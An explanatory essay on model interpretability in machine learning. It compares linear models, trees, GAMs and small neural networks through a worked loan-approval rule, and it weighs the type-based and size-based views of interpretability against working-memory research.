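# What makes a model interpretable, and why people draw the line in different places

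## Models, their descriptions, and the question of which ones people can understand

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?* defines it in roughly those words and contrasts interpretable models with black boxes, whose workings are opaque even to experts. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Researchers, companies and courts all rely on the distinction but draw it in different places.

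### The main kinds of model

A model is a function, usually fitted to data, that turns inputs into an output such as a score or a class. A feature is one of the inputs, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of one pixel. A parameter is a number inside the model that is set during training and stays fixed afterwards. This definition of a model covers much more than machine learning. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) counts Newton's law of gravitation as a model with a single parameter, G, and takes as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from such laws only in size.

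A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression is a linear model that also uses a fixed curve to convert the total into a probability. A points score is a linear model with a few small whole-number weights, so that someone can do the sum without a computer. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reproduce one for sleep apnea: 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, another 2 if it is at least 40, and minus 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she screens positive.

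A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve, so risk can, for example, rise with age until 50 and then level off. It still adds up one contribution per feature. A straight line is a kind of curve, so every linear model is also a GAM.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader tries in order, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin and colleagues note that turning each path to a leaf into a rule converts a tree into a rule list.

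An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, typically by a majority or weighted vote. Random forests and boosted trees are ensembles of decision trees. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons between the inputs and the output are called "hidden". One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar sees no chance in *Methods Overview* that a person could follow them all.

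### One loan rule in four forms

Suppose a bank approves a loan when at least two of three conditions hold: the applicant has an income above a set amount, has been in the same job for two years, and has missed no payments in the past year. We can record each condition as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Only eight combinations are possible, so a table can hold the whole function from conditions to decisions.

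| Income | Job | Payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

As a points score, the rule gives one point for each condition and approves at a total of 2 or more.

As a decision tree, the model tests income first and then whether the applicant has a steady job. If the income is high enough, the tree approves applicants with a steady job and decides the rest by their payment record. If the income is too low, it rejects applicants without a steady job and decides the rest by their payment record. The tree has five tests and six leaves.

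The rule also fits in a neural network with two hidden neurons. Let s be the sum of the three inputs. One neuron computes ReLU(s − 1), the other computes ReLU(s − 2), and the output is

ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

When s is 0 or 1, both neurons return 0 and so does the network. When s is 2 they return 1 and 0, and when s is 3 they return 2 and 1, so the output is 1 in both cases. The network contains ten numbers: six input weights (all equal to 1), the offsets −1 and −2, and the output weights 1 and −1.

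These four objects compute exactly the same function. If interpretability is a property of the function, nobody can consistently call the tree interpretable and the network a black box. The two can differ if interpretability depends on how the function is written down, but then whether a model is interpretable is partly a question about notation.

Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model's interpretability depends mostly on its form. They point out that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether G has its true value or equals 1, because readers understand the law through the shape of the formula. They say "mostly" because special values, such as zero, can make a formula simpler. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's function is enough to describe what the model does, but that interpreting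 the model requires understanding the underlying computation.

Scaling up the loan rule gives this view some support. Suppose the bank checks 20 conditions and requires at least 11.

| Form | 3 conditions, at least 2 | 20 conditions, at least 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 8 rows | 1,048,576 rows |
| Points score | 3 weights and a threshold | 20 weights and a threshold |
| Decision tree | 5 tests, 6 leaves | 352,715 tests, 352,716 leaves |
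| Network with two hidden neurons | 10 numbers | 44 numbers |

The tree becomes very large because a path can end only after 11 yeses or 10 noes, and every sequence of answers that reaches either count needs its own leaf. It is too large for anyone to read, whereas the rule "one point each, approve at 11" is short, and the network is small too.

Two models of the same type can differ in form in this sense. A linear model with weights 53.2, 41.1 and 47.9 and a threshold of 60 also computes the three-condition rule, since any two of the weights add up to more than 60 and no single weight exceeds it. Like the points score, this model is linear, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to see that the rule is "two out of three". Rudin and colleagues make the same complaint about decimal weights, which they say make it harder to work out in one's head what would change a score.

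There is also a case for calling the function itself interpretable. With eight possible inputs, anyone who can run the network can fill in the table and read the rule off it, and they then understand the function, whichever form they started from. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) builds a definition along these lines. A function is interpretable to a user if running the model and translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating the inputs and letting the user work it out. This definition compares only inputs and outputs, so it gives the same result for all four loan models. Barbiero and colleagues accept that this makes any function interpretable in principle, though not easily and not to everyone. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree, since the two answers may agree on some inputs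 and not on others.

Which side seems right depends partly on what a person wants to do. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that some explanation methods give the same explanation for two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms. A rejected applicant has no reason to mind that, but an engineer who has to change the model might. If the bank decides to require all three conditions, the engineer changes one number in the points score and two in the network, but has to rebuild part of the tree.

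### Building a readable model, or explaining an unreadable one

One of the two ways people try to get an understandable model is to restrict its form before training so that people can read it. Such a model is called interpretable by design. In Rudin and colleagues' formulation, training then minimizes the model's average error plus a penalty for being hard to read. For a decision tree, the penalty can be a constant times the number of leaves, and a larger constant gives a smaller tree. The right restrictions depend on the subject. Using few features helps with medical records, but using only a few pixels would not make a photograph classifier easier to understand.

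A post hoc explanation is an account of a model, produced by a separate method after the model is trained. One example is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton says the attraction is that developers can learn something about an opaque model without replacing it or losing accuracy. Rudin and colleagues object that a saliency map is like an estate agent who says the price of a house came from the roof and the backyard, without saying how. They also argue that an explanation which approximates an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model.

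The boundary between interpretability by design and interpretation after training is not sharp. Logistic regression is a standard example of interpretability by design, but Molnar points out that users usually have to convert its weights into odds ratios to make sense of them, which is a step after training.

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global description covers what a model does on all its inputs, such as "approve when at least two conditions hold". A local description explains why the model gave one output. For example, this applicant was refused because they had the income but neither the steady job nor the clean payment record, either of which would have been enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that scientists and people looking for bias need the global kind, while someone who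 wants a justification for a single decision needs the local kind. Both descriptions are short for the loan rule, but a local description may be all that anyone can offer for a large network.

### "You'll know it when you see it"

People usually claim that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call this folklore in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, use the same word for the related belief that a single tree is interpretable and an ensemble of trees is a black box. Lipton doubts the first claim, at least until someone specifies which notion of interpretability it refers to. The bank's two-neuron network and its 352,716-leaf tree also count against that claim, although its defenders could fairly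 reply that nobody deploys either one.

Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers tended to support claims of interpretability in two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable and then looked for the most accurate member of the class. Both approaches, they wrote, rest largely on "some notion of 'you'll know it when you see it.'" They considered people's immediate reactions a reasonable first check, since interpretability is about people. But those reactions are not enough to determine whether all the models in an approved class are equally interpretable, how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples, or whether every application needs the same thing.

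The statistician Roger Peng agreed within days. In *When do we need interpretability?* (2017), he wrote that the field had no real definition of interpretability. He added that even the common view that parametric models are more interpretable was fairly fuzzy. Parametric models are, roughly, those with a fixed formula and a set number of parameters.

Intuitions about which models are interpretable also conflict. Doshi-Velez and Kim include gradient boosted trees in their examples of classes that researchers had claimed were interpretable, while Bassan and colleagues give them as an example of what people often treat as a black box. Comparing interpretability across model types is still a problem. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa and colleagues (2026) benchmarked a range of supposedly interpretable methods. They counted nonzero weights in the linear models and nodes in the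 trees, but declined to rank the families against each other on interpretability.

### What depends on the verdict

Whether a model counts as interpretable matters little for an advertising server. In other settings, it affects which models people use. According to Lipton, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

It also matters for audits. COMPAS, a score that influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions across the United States, is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see its formula. Rudin and colleagues argue that when the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS for racial bias, it found that race was important in an approximation to the model and wrongly assumed the same of COMPAS itself, which it could not check without the formula.

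Legal rights are also at stake. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check, and the European Union's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation that made it possible to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

People who want something firmer than recognition on sight have proposed at least six tests:

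- Type: linear models, small rule lists and trees pass, while ensembles and neural networks fail.
- Size: a model passes if a person can hold it in mind and work out its output in reasonable time, a property called simulatability.
- Enumeration: a model passes if someone can list every possible input together with its output.
- Scope: the verdict depends on whether people can describe the whole model, only some of its parts, or only single predictions.
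- Cost of answers: a model passes if a computer can quickly answer precise questions about it, such as which smallest change to an input would alter the output.
- Audience and purpose: a model passes or fails only for particular people who need to understand it for a particular task.

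## The view that interpretability belongs to the type of model

The simplest of these tests is to ask which family a model belongs to, and textbooks and surveys mostly organize the subject this way. Molnar's *Methods Overview* lists linear regression, logistic regression, decision trees and decision rules among the basic models that are interpretable by design. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) sorts interpretable models into three groups. Linear models and GAMs add up the contributions of features. Rule lists and trees apply conditions. Instance-based models compare a new case with stored ones, as in k-nearest neighbors, which finds the k most similar past cases and usually takes a majority vote. Guidotti and colleagues consider all of these interpretable because they resemble ways people reason, and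 they include neural networks and ensembles among their examples of models that are not interpretable.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) has a table of model families that marks ensembles and multilayer neural networks "not applicable" for every kind of transparency. But the paper also says that the distinction between transparent and opaque models is not really binary, and that calling trees and linear regression transparent and random forests and deep learning opaque is a convention.

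In the strong form of the view, linear regressions and trees are always simulatable, while a neural network "is never able to satisfy this condition". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) puts the view in these words only to reject it.

### The case for judging by type

The best argument for the view is that a model's form is settled before training. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, can only return a linear model, whatever the data. Rudin and colleagues therefore count the choice of a form, such as a tree, as an interpretability constraint in its own right. Guidotti and colleagues think the opacity of black boxes often comes from the set of functions an algorithm searches rather than from the algorithm itself, so the remedy is to search a more readable set.

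A second advantage is that judging a model requires no experiment. Anyone who has the formula can check whether it is a sum of one-feature terms, and two people who check will agree. Billa et al. trained models more than 700,000 times for their benchmark, and could not have shown all of those models to test subjects. But Honegger, following Doshi-Velez and Kim, notes that formal stand-ins for interpretability work best when someone has already tested the model class on people. If so, some of the type view's credibility comes from the user studies that it lets people skip.

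The third argument is that a model's structure limits what can be hidden in it. If a bank scores applicants using a GAM with one curve for age and one for missed payments, missed payments cannot lower the score more for applicants under 25, because no term contains both features. An auditor who looks at every curve sees everything the score depends on. This holds only for the score. If another curve converts the score into a probability, the same number of points can still change the probability more for some applicants than for others.

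Harmful errors in a model are easier to find if people can read its parts. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had kept them alive. In an additive model, the error is a single term for asthma with the wrong sign, and a doctor who reads through the terms can find it. Such errors are harder to find in a decision tree, where any leaf can hold a strange rule that doesn't affect the others, so someone has to read every leaf.

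### Why linear models and trees are easy to read

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what the approved families have in common. The question concerns understanding the function as a whole. For Räz, people understand a function to the extent that they can, for example, say how changing an input would change the output, or picture the function's overall shape.

A linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ.

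Räz gives four reasons why a linear model is easy to grasp. Its graph is flat, a line for one input and a plane for two. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts. The inputs' contributions add up without affecting each other. Lastly, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere. If one more year in a job raises one applicant's score by 2 points, it raises every applicant's by 2 points. Only linear models have this last property, so a reader can learn the whole function by testing it at one place.

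A decision tree works differently. It cuts the space of inputs into boxes and gives every input in a box the same output. The formula is

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a box, cᵢ is its output, and I equals 1 if x is in the box and 0 otherwise. A tree is readable because each box has a short description: the list of test results on the way to its leaf. The drawing also still works when there are too many inputs to plot. But the output in one box tells a reader nothing about the box next to it, so people have to start from the whole layout and work down.

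Räz found no mathematical property that explains why both linear models and small decision trees are interpretable. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (always rising or always falling). The two families share only constant functions, which return the same output for every input. Räz concludes that interpretability has two separate paradigms.

This is a problem for the view that the interpretable families form a single natural kind, but less of a problem for the list itself. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, the preprint of the same paper, calls the variety "benign" and compares it to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but people can still check each proof. On this account, each family needs its own argument for being on the list, and linear models and small trees both have a good one.

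### What additive models give up

GAMs are a useful middle case because they lose the advantages of linear models one at a time. A GAM has the form

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ).

The reader first loses the single number that summed up each feature, and has to look at a whole curve instead. The model is still additive, so moving from age 30 to age 40 has the same effect whatever the other features are. The reader can therefore study one plot at a time.

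Adding terms for pairs of features gives a model called a GA²M. A pair term such as f₁₂(age, blood pressure) can be drawn as a heat map, a grid in which color shows how much each combination adds. The curve for age no longer gives the full effect of age. A model with 20 features that uses every pair has 190 heat maps, 19 of which involve age. In practice, people keep only a few pairs.

A single flat plot cannot show a term for three features. One could draw a heat map for each value of the third feature, but few people could picture them all together, and 20 features make 1,140 possible triples. Even advocates are wary of such terms. In their guide to choosing a model, Rudin and colleagues recommend GAMs for continuous data "with at most quadratic interactions", meaning interactions between pairs of features.

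Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) reach the same point by another route. The method builds a model out of hinges, which are the ReLU function from the loan network and its mirror image: zero on one side of a threshold and a sloping straight line on the other. At each step the algorithm multiplies a term already in the model by a pair of hinges, choosing whichever pair reduces the error most. Afterwards it prunes terms that contribute little. The result is a long sum of products that is hard to read as it stands, but the terms can be regrouped by the features they contain:

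f(X) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ) + …

As Räz explains, this shows which features act alone and which act together, and a reader can plot the first two groups. MARS differs from a GAM in more than readability, because its one-feature pieces are made of straight segments, while a GAM's curves can take almost any smooth shape. The pruning step penalizes both the number of features and the number of splits. Weighing one against the other means choosing between the linear and the tree kind of simplicity, and no theory determines how to do this.

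It is tempting to conclude that interpretability ends at two-way interactions. Räz thinks this is a mistake, because even fairly small trees contain interactions of a higher degree. The bank's two-out-of-three rule is an example. Call the three conditions a, b and c, each 0 or 1. Written as a sum of terms, the rule is

ab + ac + bc − 2abc,

and no sum of one-way and two-way terms can replace it. By the heat-map standard this is a three-way model and should fail. Yet the tree for it has six leaves, and the points score is simpler still, because it adds the conditions first and applies a threshold afterwards. Rudin and colleagues' guide has the same feature: it caps GAMs at pairs but recommends trees and rule lists for categorical data with interactions beyond pairs. So there is no general limit on interactions that marks off the interpretable families. Each form has its own way of becoming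 unreadable.

### Counterexamples

Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. With enough features, rules or levels, they can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model with 10,000 features takes 10,000 multiplications to run, while the loan network contains ten numbers. But a tree can be huge and still quick to use. The tree for the 20-condition loan rule has 352,716 leaves but settles an application in at most 20 tests, so a person could follow it for a single applicant without knowing what it does in general.

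Lipton also objects that a linear model often needs heavily processed features to match a deep network, and a weight on a feature that nobody can describe is not very informative. The network may at least start from raw inputs that mean something. Weights are also sensitive to the choice of features. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

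Räz accepts most of this but disputes its relevance. Every type of model becomes harder to understand as the number of inputs grows, so this is not a particular weakness of linear models. The fragile weights are a problem for someone who wants to learn about flu, but a reader can understand how a model uses vaccination while being wrong about its actual effect. I think that answers the point about flu but not the one about engineered features, since a reader who cannot say what an input is has not understood the function either.

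Molnar gives three cases that sit on the boundary. The first is boosting, which trains trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the sum so far. People usually class the result as a black box, but it is easier to interpret when each tree has depth 1 and so makes a single test on a single feature. Suppose one tree adds 1 point for age above 40, another adds 2 points for age above 60, and a third subtracts 1 point for income above a set amount. The first two combine into one step curve for age, which is 0 up to 40, 1 from there up to 60, and 3 above 60. Any number of depth-1 trees can be combined in this way into one curve per feature, which makes the ensemble something like a GAM. Raising the depth to 2 moves the model across the line, because a tree can then test age and then income, and the model can include interactions between pairs of features.

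Molnar's second case is logistic regression. Users can convert its weights into odds ratios, but these do not directly show how a feature changes the probability. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds for each unit of the feature, which raises a probability of 50% to about 67% but a probability of 1% to only about 2%. Linear models are easy to interpret because a change in a feature has the same effect everywhere. In logistic regression, this is not true of the effect on probability, which is what most users care about. To summarize that effect, they compute marginal effects, which measure how the probability responds to a feature, and this technique also works on other kinds of model.

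The third case involves Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the model's features. People mostly use them to explain black boxes. For a linear regression, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times its value, minus the average of that product over the data. If each year in a job is worth 2 points, and an applicant has 5 years where the average is 3, the Shapley value is 10 − 6 = 4. Someone who reads the linear model directly and says "this applicant gets 4 points more than average for job history" has done the same calculation as the post hoc method.

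### A default for models of modest size

Defenders can reply that the list is a default about the models people usually build, so a 10,000-feature regression doesn't refute it, just as penguins don't refute the general claim that birds fly. Honegger rejects the strong form of the view but still calls linear regressions and trees straightforward to interpret as long as their complexity stays manageable. Belle and Papantonis accept that a neural network with no hidden layers could count as simulatable, and say that the convention survives partly because people rarely deploy such networks.

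This defense is reasonable, but it makes interpretability depend on size as well as type, so someone has to define a modest size. Honegger suggests a regression with two variables or a tree with four leaves, for a person of normal cognition, which would rule out most models in use. The next test is an attempt to derive a limit from human working memory.

Model type still matters after this concession. Guidotti and colleagues measure complexity by counting nonzero weights in a linear model, rules and conditions in a tree, and retrieved cases in k-nearest neighbors, so the type determines what a person should count. In a very wide linear model, unlike a wide network, each weight also still gives the exact effect of its feature on the output, even if nobody can take in all the weights.

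### How one benchmark sorted the families

The 2026 benchmark by Billa et al. uses this default. It compares nine regression and seven classification methods on 216 datasets and assigns each method to one of three categories adapted from Lipton and others.

| Category | What a person can do | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | inspect the whole model and work out an output | decision trees, optimal sparse trees, symbolic regression (a search for a short formula) |
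| Decomposable | analyze each component separately | linear and logistic regression and their extensions, two kinds of GAM |
| Algorithmically transparent | scrutinize the process from input to output | k-nearest neighbors, naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent) |

Billa et al. assign models to categories by family, but size limits help justify some of the assignments. They kept trees simulatable by capping their depth at 6, which allows up to 64 leaves, sixteen times Honegger's limit. They did not cap the number of features in plain linear regression. Polynomial regression could multiply up to three features together, one more than Rudin and colleagues recommend for GAMs. Billa et al. acknowledge that polynomial regression loses transparency because the number of terms grows so quickly, yet they keep it in the same category as ordinary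 regression.

The third category, "algorithmic transparency", is the least convincing. Lipton used the term for the training procedure, for instance when people can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Billa et al. use it for models whose path from input to output can be inspected, a definition that a neural network with published weights seems to meet.

The two GAMs are a bigger problem for the strong form of the view. One, the explainable boosting machine, is built by gradient boosting, and the other is a neural network restricted to an additive form. A rule that rejects all ensembles and all neural networks would reject both. The best version of the type view can probably accommodate them, because it takes "type" to mean the form of the finished function, not how it was produced.

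That version still needs an independent reason to trust the list. Billa et al. mention an earlier study whose interpretability criteria ranked decision trees low, a result they call counter-intuitive. The criteria may have been bad, but researchers who reject a measure because it disagrees with the list cannot also use measures of that kind to show that the list is right.

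## The view that a model must be small enough to hold in mind

If linear models and trees are readable only at modest sizes, it makes sense to judge models by size rather than by family. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton writes that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and calls this property simulatability. In Lipton's more practical version, a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. This fits the common claim that sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero, are more interpretable than dense ones that use the same inputs.

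A model can meet one version of this standard without meeting the other. Someone with a pencil can do 1,000 multiplications in an afternoon without ever having the whole model in mind. Lipton makes a related distinction between the size of the whole model and the computation needed for one prediction. In a decision tree, the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of a path from the first test to a leaf.

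### One rule, several sizes

Suppose the bank now checks 25 conditions and approves anyone who meets at least 13. The rule still fits in a one-line sentence, but as a decision tree it needs 10,400,600 leaves. As in the 20-condition tree, a path ends once the outcome is settled, here at 13 yeses or 13 noes. If we count any unchecked conditions as noes, each approving path matches a different choice of 13 conditions out of 25, so there are 5,200,300 of them. By symmetry, the same number of paths end in rejection. Reading one leaf per second without a break would take about 120 days.

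Yet a single decision takes only 13 to 25 tests, or about 22 on average if yes and no are equally likely. The whole tree is far too large to hold in mind, but working through one prediction is about as easy as filling in a long form.

Other ways of writing the rule give other sizes:

| Form | Whole model | Work for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Points score | 25 weights of 1 and a threshold | up to 25 additions and a comparison |
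| Decision tree | 10,400,600 leaves | 13 to 25 tests |
| Flowchart whose branches can rejoin | 169 tests | 13 to 25 tests |
| List of every set of 13 conditions that is enough for approval | 5,200,300 rules | up to 5,200,300 rules |

The flowchart is much smaller than the tree because it tracks only the number of yeses and noes so far. Each count runs from 0 to 12 while the decision is still open, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 situations. The tree has the same questions in the same order, but it has a separate branch for every sequence of answers, even when two sequences lead to the same counts. The size of the rule therefore depends on the form in which it is written.

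The length of a model's shortest form may not be the right measure of its size. A person who receives the tree may not know that a one-line version exists, and finding it could be harder than using the tree. The one-line version is also short partly because it doesn't name the 25 conditions, which anyone applying it would need, and partly because readers already know how to count.

### Seven chunks, or four

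People who want a limit on size often turn to the psychology of memory. *Interpretability* (2020), a set of lecture slides from an MIT course, starts from the claim that people understand simple models and cites the psychologist George Miller in support. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), Miller brought together several kinds of task in which people seemed able to manage about seven things. In the best known, repeating a list, most adults can recall about seven digits, letters or words. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

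Miller's more important conclusion was that short-term memory holds a limited number of chunks, units that a person treats as one item. A word carries far more information than a digit, because there are ten digits and many thousands of words, yet people can repeat lists of roughly similar length. People can also learn to make bigger chunks. Miller described how the psychologist Sidney Smith practiced renaming groups of 1s and 0s as single numbers, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. People can normally repeat about nine binary digits, and Smith got to about 40. He could have remembered an applicant's answers to all 25 loan conditions this way, but he would still have had to count the 1s.

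*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued that the limit is lower, about four chunks on average. Cowan defines a chunk as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. For example, the letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most people but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan's estimate comes from experiments that prevent people from grouping or rehearsing the items. On Cowan's account, people reach seven only by using such strategies.

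Miller came to agree. *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) quotes an email in which Miller recalled a remark by Herbert Simon, another founder of the field: "George had the right idea, but the wrong number." Miller thought Simon's number was three. In another email, Miller said he had returned to the topic only occasionally, when someone who apparently hadn't read his article overgeneralized its conclusions.

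Even the lower number varies. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (2019) reports estimates of about eight for digits, six for concrete words, four to five for colors, and only one to two for shaded cubes. The estimate can also depend on how experimenters score recall. As *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) recounts, Chen and Cowan found that when people had to recall words in exact order, they did about as well on eight single words as on four pairs they had already learned. Pairing the words did not help, so the limit seemed to be on the number of words. When order didn't matter, people did about as well on six pairs as on six single words, so the limit seemed to be on the number of chunks.

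### Why four chunks does not mean four weights

Cowan's estimate doesn't work as a rule such as "no more than four weights", because even a very small model can be within the limit or over it depending on what one counts. The sleep apnea score contains six numbers, five point values and a threshold. Two of the values concern body mass index, however, and a doctor may well treat them as one item, which leaves four: age, hypertension, weight and sex. Someone who adds up the score also has to remember the running total.

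The experiments also leave out things that people do when they read a model. Cowan excludes tasks in which the items stay in view, because people can look again to refresh their memory. Cowan also excludes tasks in which people have to store intermediate results, because these take up the same space. Someone working through a printed model can look back at the weights, and so can handle far more than four, but also has to remember a running total, which leaves less room for everything else. Cowan points out that tasks with constant updating can be difficult even when people only have to keep track of the last three items.

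Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using outside aids to save mental effort. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (2025) gives the example of writing down a phone number. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) reports that external reminders can cut errors by a factor of ten or more in experiments where people have to remember to do something later. Those experiments didn't test people reading a model, but paper would probably help there too.

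Writing a model down does not mean that anyone holds it in mind. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, note that people who save information externally tend not to try to memorize it also. A loan officer with a printed points score might process every application correctly but be unable to say, without the sheet, which conditions count most. That officer would meet Lipton's practical version of simulatability but not the strict one.

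Expertise also changes the count. Chase and Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and then asked them to reconstruct it. A master grouped the pieces into larger units than weaker players did, a result that *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes as beyond doubt after several replications. Chase and Simon proposed that experts have the same memory capacity as beginners but fill it with bigger chunks. The master's large advantage in recall did not carry over to boards with randomly rearranged pieces, as *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* recounts, because the familiar patterns were gone.

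If people take in models the way they take in chess positions, a cardiologist could grasp a heart-risk score with a dozen items more easily than a statistician could, as long as the items fall into groups that cardiologists know. The advantage should shrink or disappear if the training algorithm has picked a dozen unrelated features, even though the number of weights is the same.

### What developers count, and how they keep it low

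Developers need a number they can compute without asking a psychologist. The common choices are simple counts, and each of them leaves something out.

| Measure | Usual models | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | linear models, points scores | whether the weights are easy to add up |
| Leaves | trees | how long the paths are |
| Depth, the most tests on any path | trees | how many paths there are |
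| Rules | rule lists | how long each rule is |
| Conditions per rule | rule lists | the earlier rules that did not apply |

The tree for the 25-condition rule has a depth of only 25 but has 10,400,600 leaves. Depth is a loose limit on size because each extra level can double the number of leaves.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) reproduces a rule list that estimates whether customers will leave a service provider. It has six rules and a default, and no rule has more than two conditions. The first rule gives customers with a one-year contract who stream movies a 20% chance of leaving. The third gives customers with a one-year contract a 5.4% chance. Someone who reads only the third rule will apply it to everyone with a one-year contract, but the first rule already covers those who stream movies. The further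 down a rule is, the more a reader has to remember to know whom it covers.

To keep the count low, developers usually use the kind of penalty that Rudin and colleagues describe. Suppose one tree has 4 leaves and gets 12% of cases wrong, while another has 10 leaves and gets 8% wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf added to the error rate, the small tree's total is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 and the large tree's is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so training selects the small tree. With a penalty of 0.005, the totals are 0.14 and 0.13, so training selects the large one. The penalty sets how much accuracy a leaf must add to be included, and the psychology of memory doesn't determine what that amount should be.

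The lasso, a common way to fit sparse linear models, works a little differently. It charges for the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs:

average error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where λ is the price. The charge per unit is the same however small a weight is. If the first bit of weight on a feature reduces the error by less than it costs, the best weight for that feature is exactly zero, and the feature drops out of the model. The lasso also shrinks the weights that remain, which a penalty on the number of features would not do.

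Post hoc methods use the same device. LIME explains one prediction of a black box by fitting a simple model to the black box's behavior on similar inputs. As *Interpretability* sets out, it looks for the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box, πₓ measures how close other inputs are to the input x, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nonzero weights. For text, the slides describe a limit on complexity instead of a penalty. The user chooses K, and the explanation may contain at most K words.

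### What a size test gets right

A size test can explain the list of approved model families, which the type view could not. Small linear models and small decision trees lack the shared mathematical property that Räz looked for, but both are small enough for a reader to take in. Size also explains the awkward cases, since a regression with 10,000 features fails the test and the loan network with ten numbers might pass.

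Like the type test, a size test is easy to apply, and a training algorithm can compute a model's size. The test also reflects a real limit on working memory. Psychologists disagree about whether that limit is three chunks or seven, but none of them thinks people can keep hundreds of unrelated items in mind at once. If the view is right, people should do worse with larger models of the same kind, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

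The weakness of this view is that someone can work through a small model without understanding it. Anyone with a calculator can run the loan model with three decimal weights, but many people could do so repeatedly without noticing that the rule is "two out of three". Broniatowski draws on research suggesting that people prefer to decide based on a gist, a simple summary of what something means for them, even when they also remember the exact details. By that standard, a short rule list may still be a set of instructions to follow by rote. Researchers have also had trouble understanding some tiny neural networks. It therefore seems that a model must be small to be held in mind, but that small size doesn't guarantee understanding.

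### How long is reasonable, and one more coefficient

Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. If a person needs five seconds for each multiplication, a model with 25 weights takes about two minutes, one with 10,000 takes 14 hours, and one with a billion takes 158 years. Nobody can simulate the largest of these in a reasonable time under any plausible definition of "reasonable".

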